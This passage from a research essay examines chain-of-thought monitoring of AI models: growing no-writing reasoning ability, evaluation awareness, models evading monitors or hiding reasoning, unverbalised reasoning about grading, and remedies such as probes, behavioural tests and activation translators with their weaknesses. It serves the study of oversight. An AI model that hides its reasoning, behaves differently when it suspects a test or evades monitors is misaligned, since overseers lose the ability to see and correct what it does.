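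If each step takes at least one layer, a model with 80 layers can't complete a chain of 81 steps, each depending on the last, without writing something down. Real steps often take several layers, though a model can also do some steps in parallel or remember the result from training. This fits the finding that Sonnet 4.5, after losing the main contents of its J-space, handled maths better when it could write out its working.

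Korbak and colleagues describe chain-of-thought monitoring as imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. The argument shows that some intermediate results must appear in the text, but a supervisor also needs the text to reveal what influenced those results. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports cases in Qwen3-8B where the text did not reveal those influences.

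The reply also does little about simple distinctions. For evaluation awareness, a model's need to reason in text offers little protection, because a model can suspect a test without a page of reasoning. That suspicion can affect a decision at the end of a long chain of thought in which every other step is written out.

For complex reasoning, the protection depends on how much a model can do before it has to write, and that amount has grown quickly. AISI measures it with maths problems that a model has to solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make models monitorable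 are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A separate estimate agrees fairly well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a wider set of tasks and estimates the length, in human working time, of tasks the model fails half the time. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra got nearly everything right on many of the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

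These figures measure difficulty, and Astra doesn't think for 40 minutes. A maths problem may also take a student a long time because of calculations that a model can do in parallel. So we can't directly infer from the figures how elaborate a plan a model could make without writing. But they show that far fewer tasks are too hard for a model to do without text than a year ago.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) assesses monitorability indirectly, through how well a model reasons without visible text and how well it can control what its reasoning text contains. Models with lower *perplexity*, which predict text better, reason better without visible text. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control over the reasoning text. The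 researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

This weakens the reply, because developers train models to predict text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish such evidence for their own models. draganover also mentions reports that Astra is a *looped transformer*, a design that sends each token through some of the same layers several times. If they are right, Astra can take more steps in sequence before it has to write anything. For example, a stack of 80 layers that runs four times allows up to 320 steps.

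Models' control over their reasoning text has also changed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models that came before Astra on instructions about their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. No model followed more than 15.4% of the instructions, and the models did worse the longer they reasoned. In that study, reinforcement learning reduced one small model's control by a factor of more than ten, the opposite of the later finding, so its effect probably depends on the details of the training. AISI has since found that recent models are better at leaving out content when told to, although they still struggle to do so throughout reasoning tens of thousands of words long.

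In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It says this finding comes mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of the model hiding reasoning inside unrelated text. It adds that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. The decline in monitorability does not show that models are hiding more in ordinary use, and AISI has no figures for how often that happens.

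The reply is weaker now but still useful. AISI considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, and a project that takes days still needs long reasoning. But the reply now depends on measurements that can go out of date with the next model. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist was one of those colleagues, and that under the European Union's code of practice, developers report these results to the EU's AI Office.

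### Remedies and their costs

When a model's text leaves out a distinction, a supervisor can ask differently, observe the model's behaviour or examine its activations. What works depends on why the distinction is missing. Better questions can bring out a distinction the model hasn't mentioned, and sometimes one it is withholding. If the model can't express the distinction, the supervisor needs evidence from its behaviour or activations.

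| Remedy | What the supervisor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice questions | A list that includes the right answer | A model that is guessing also gives an answer |
| Asking at the right moment | An idea of when the state is active | The question can change the state |
| Behavioural tests | Many realistic runs | The model may recognize the test |
| Training for more informative reasoning | Control of the training | The text may predict the answer without giving its cause |
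| Probes | Labelled examples and access to activations | They find only what someone thought to look for |
| Translators | A trained translator and access to activations | Many false statements |

A supervisor could ask a model a forced-choice question, such as whether it had taken a request for a real one, a test or a piece of fiction, instead of asking whether it had noticed anything. Smell clinics use a similar method. By the 1960s, researchers considered free naming impractical for diagnosis because so many people with a healthy nose fail at it. They recommended tests with a list of answers, which are now the most widely used smell tests, according to Hörberg and colleagues. Forced choices were also better than stated rates in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, though still poor.

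Multiple-choice questions are easy to ask, but the supervisor has to think of the right answer first so that she can include it. She should also include wrong answers that are close to the right one. In the Swedish smell test, the wrong labels for clove included cinnamon, so knowing that it was a spice wasn't enough. She also needs to check the model's answers against cases where the truth is known. If a model picks "test" in 60% of tests and 40% of real conversations, and the two are equally common, that answer raises the probability of a test only from 50% to 60%.

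A question may work better while the relevant state is still active. Sonnet 4.5 could give the length of a line when asked about it in the same passage, and Llama 3.3 70B learned to predict features of its next answer but not its general tendencies. But a question can also create the state it is meant to reveal. A model that hadn't suspected a test may well start to when someone asks whether it does. Supervisors can at least keep the question from affecting the real task by asking it in a copy of the conversation, much as Martorell and Bianchi kept their rating questions out of the conversations that followed. Each question takes extra computing time, and the model may still base its answer on a fresh look at the text instead of the earlier state.

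**Behavioural tests.** A supervisor can often find out what influences a model without asking it, by changing one detail, such as a customer's nationality, and checking whether the decision changes. This works even if the model has no words for the distinction, and it may be the only option for general tendencies that aren't present in any single run. But it needs many runs. For a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs, she needs about 3,000.

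Evaluation awareness is a more serious difficulty. If in 96% of runs a model considers whether it is being tested, only about 40 runs in 1,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and those 40 may be unusual in other ways. More realistic tests help, but they take work to build and have to keep improving as models get better at recognizing them.

Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that carries more information about its final output. The training requires no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to suit a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. In models without that loss, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

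The reward depends on how the reasoning relates to the output, not on what caused the reasoning. A chain of thought that argues well for answer B lets a reader predict B perfectly, even if the model chose B because of a hint it never mentions. A sensible next test would be to repeat the hint experiments on models trained this way.

A trained probe takes very little compute to run, and it doesn't depend on what the model reports or is able to report. In the earlier example, the model mentions a concern only 5% of the time, and 190 of the 9,990 tasks where it mentions nothing involve the concern. Suppose a probe detects 80% of these 190 and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other tasks, and that it catches unmentioned concerns as well as mentioned ones. It flags 152 concerning tasks and 490 harmless ones, so someone has to investigate 642 tasks, about a quarter of which are real problems. Among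 the tasks it doesn't flag, the probability of a concern falls from 1.9% to 0.4%, a much larger drop than the model's silence alone produced.

Training the probe, however, requires correctly labeled examples. These are easy to produce for a planted hint. For evaluation awareness, researchers can label which conversations were tests, but not which ones the model classified as tests. A probe trained on those labels may learn to detect whether a conversation is a test instead of whether the model classified it as one.

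A translator doesn't need a list of suspected problems, so it can reveal things nobody thought to look for. In training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model was reasoning about how its answers would be graded without writing this down. But translators can also miss important things. In Denamganaï's test, the translators' output never mentioned the hints that had caused a model's answers, though a probe could detect them. Translation also takes a lot of compute. At up to 500 tokens for each activation, translating a single layer over a 10,000-token conversation could take 5 million tokens, and nobody would have time to read most of them.

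Many of the verbalizer's statements are false, so someone has to check them, although claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, and one replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker, and the texts for tokens before "vodka" already mentioned Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.
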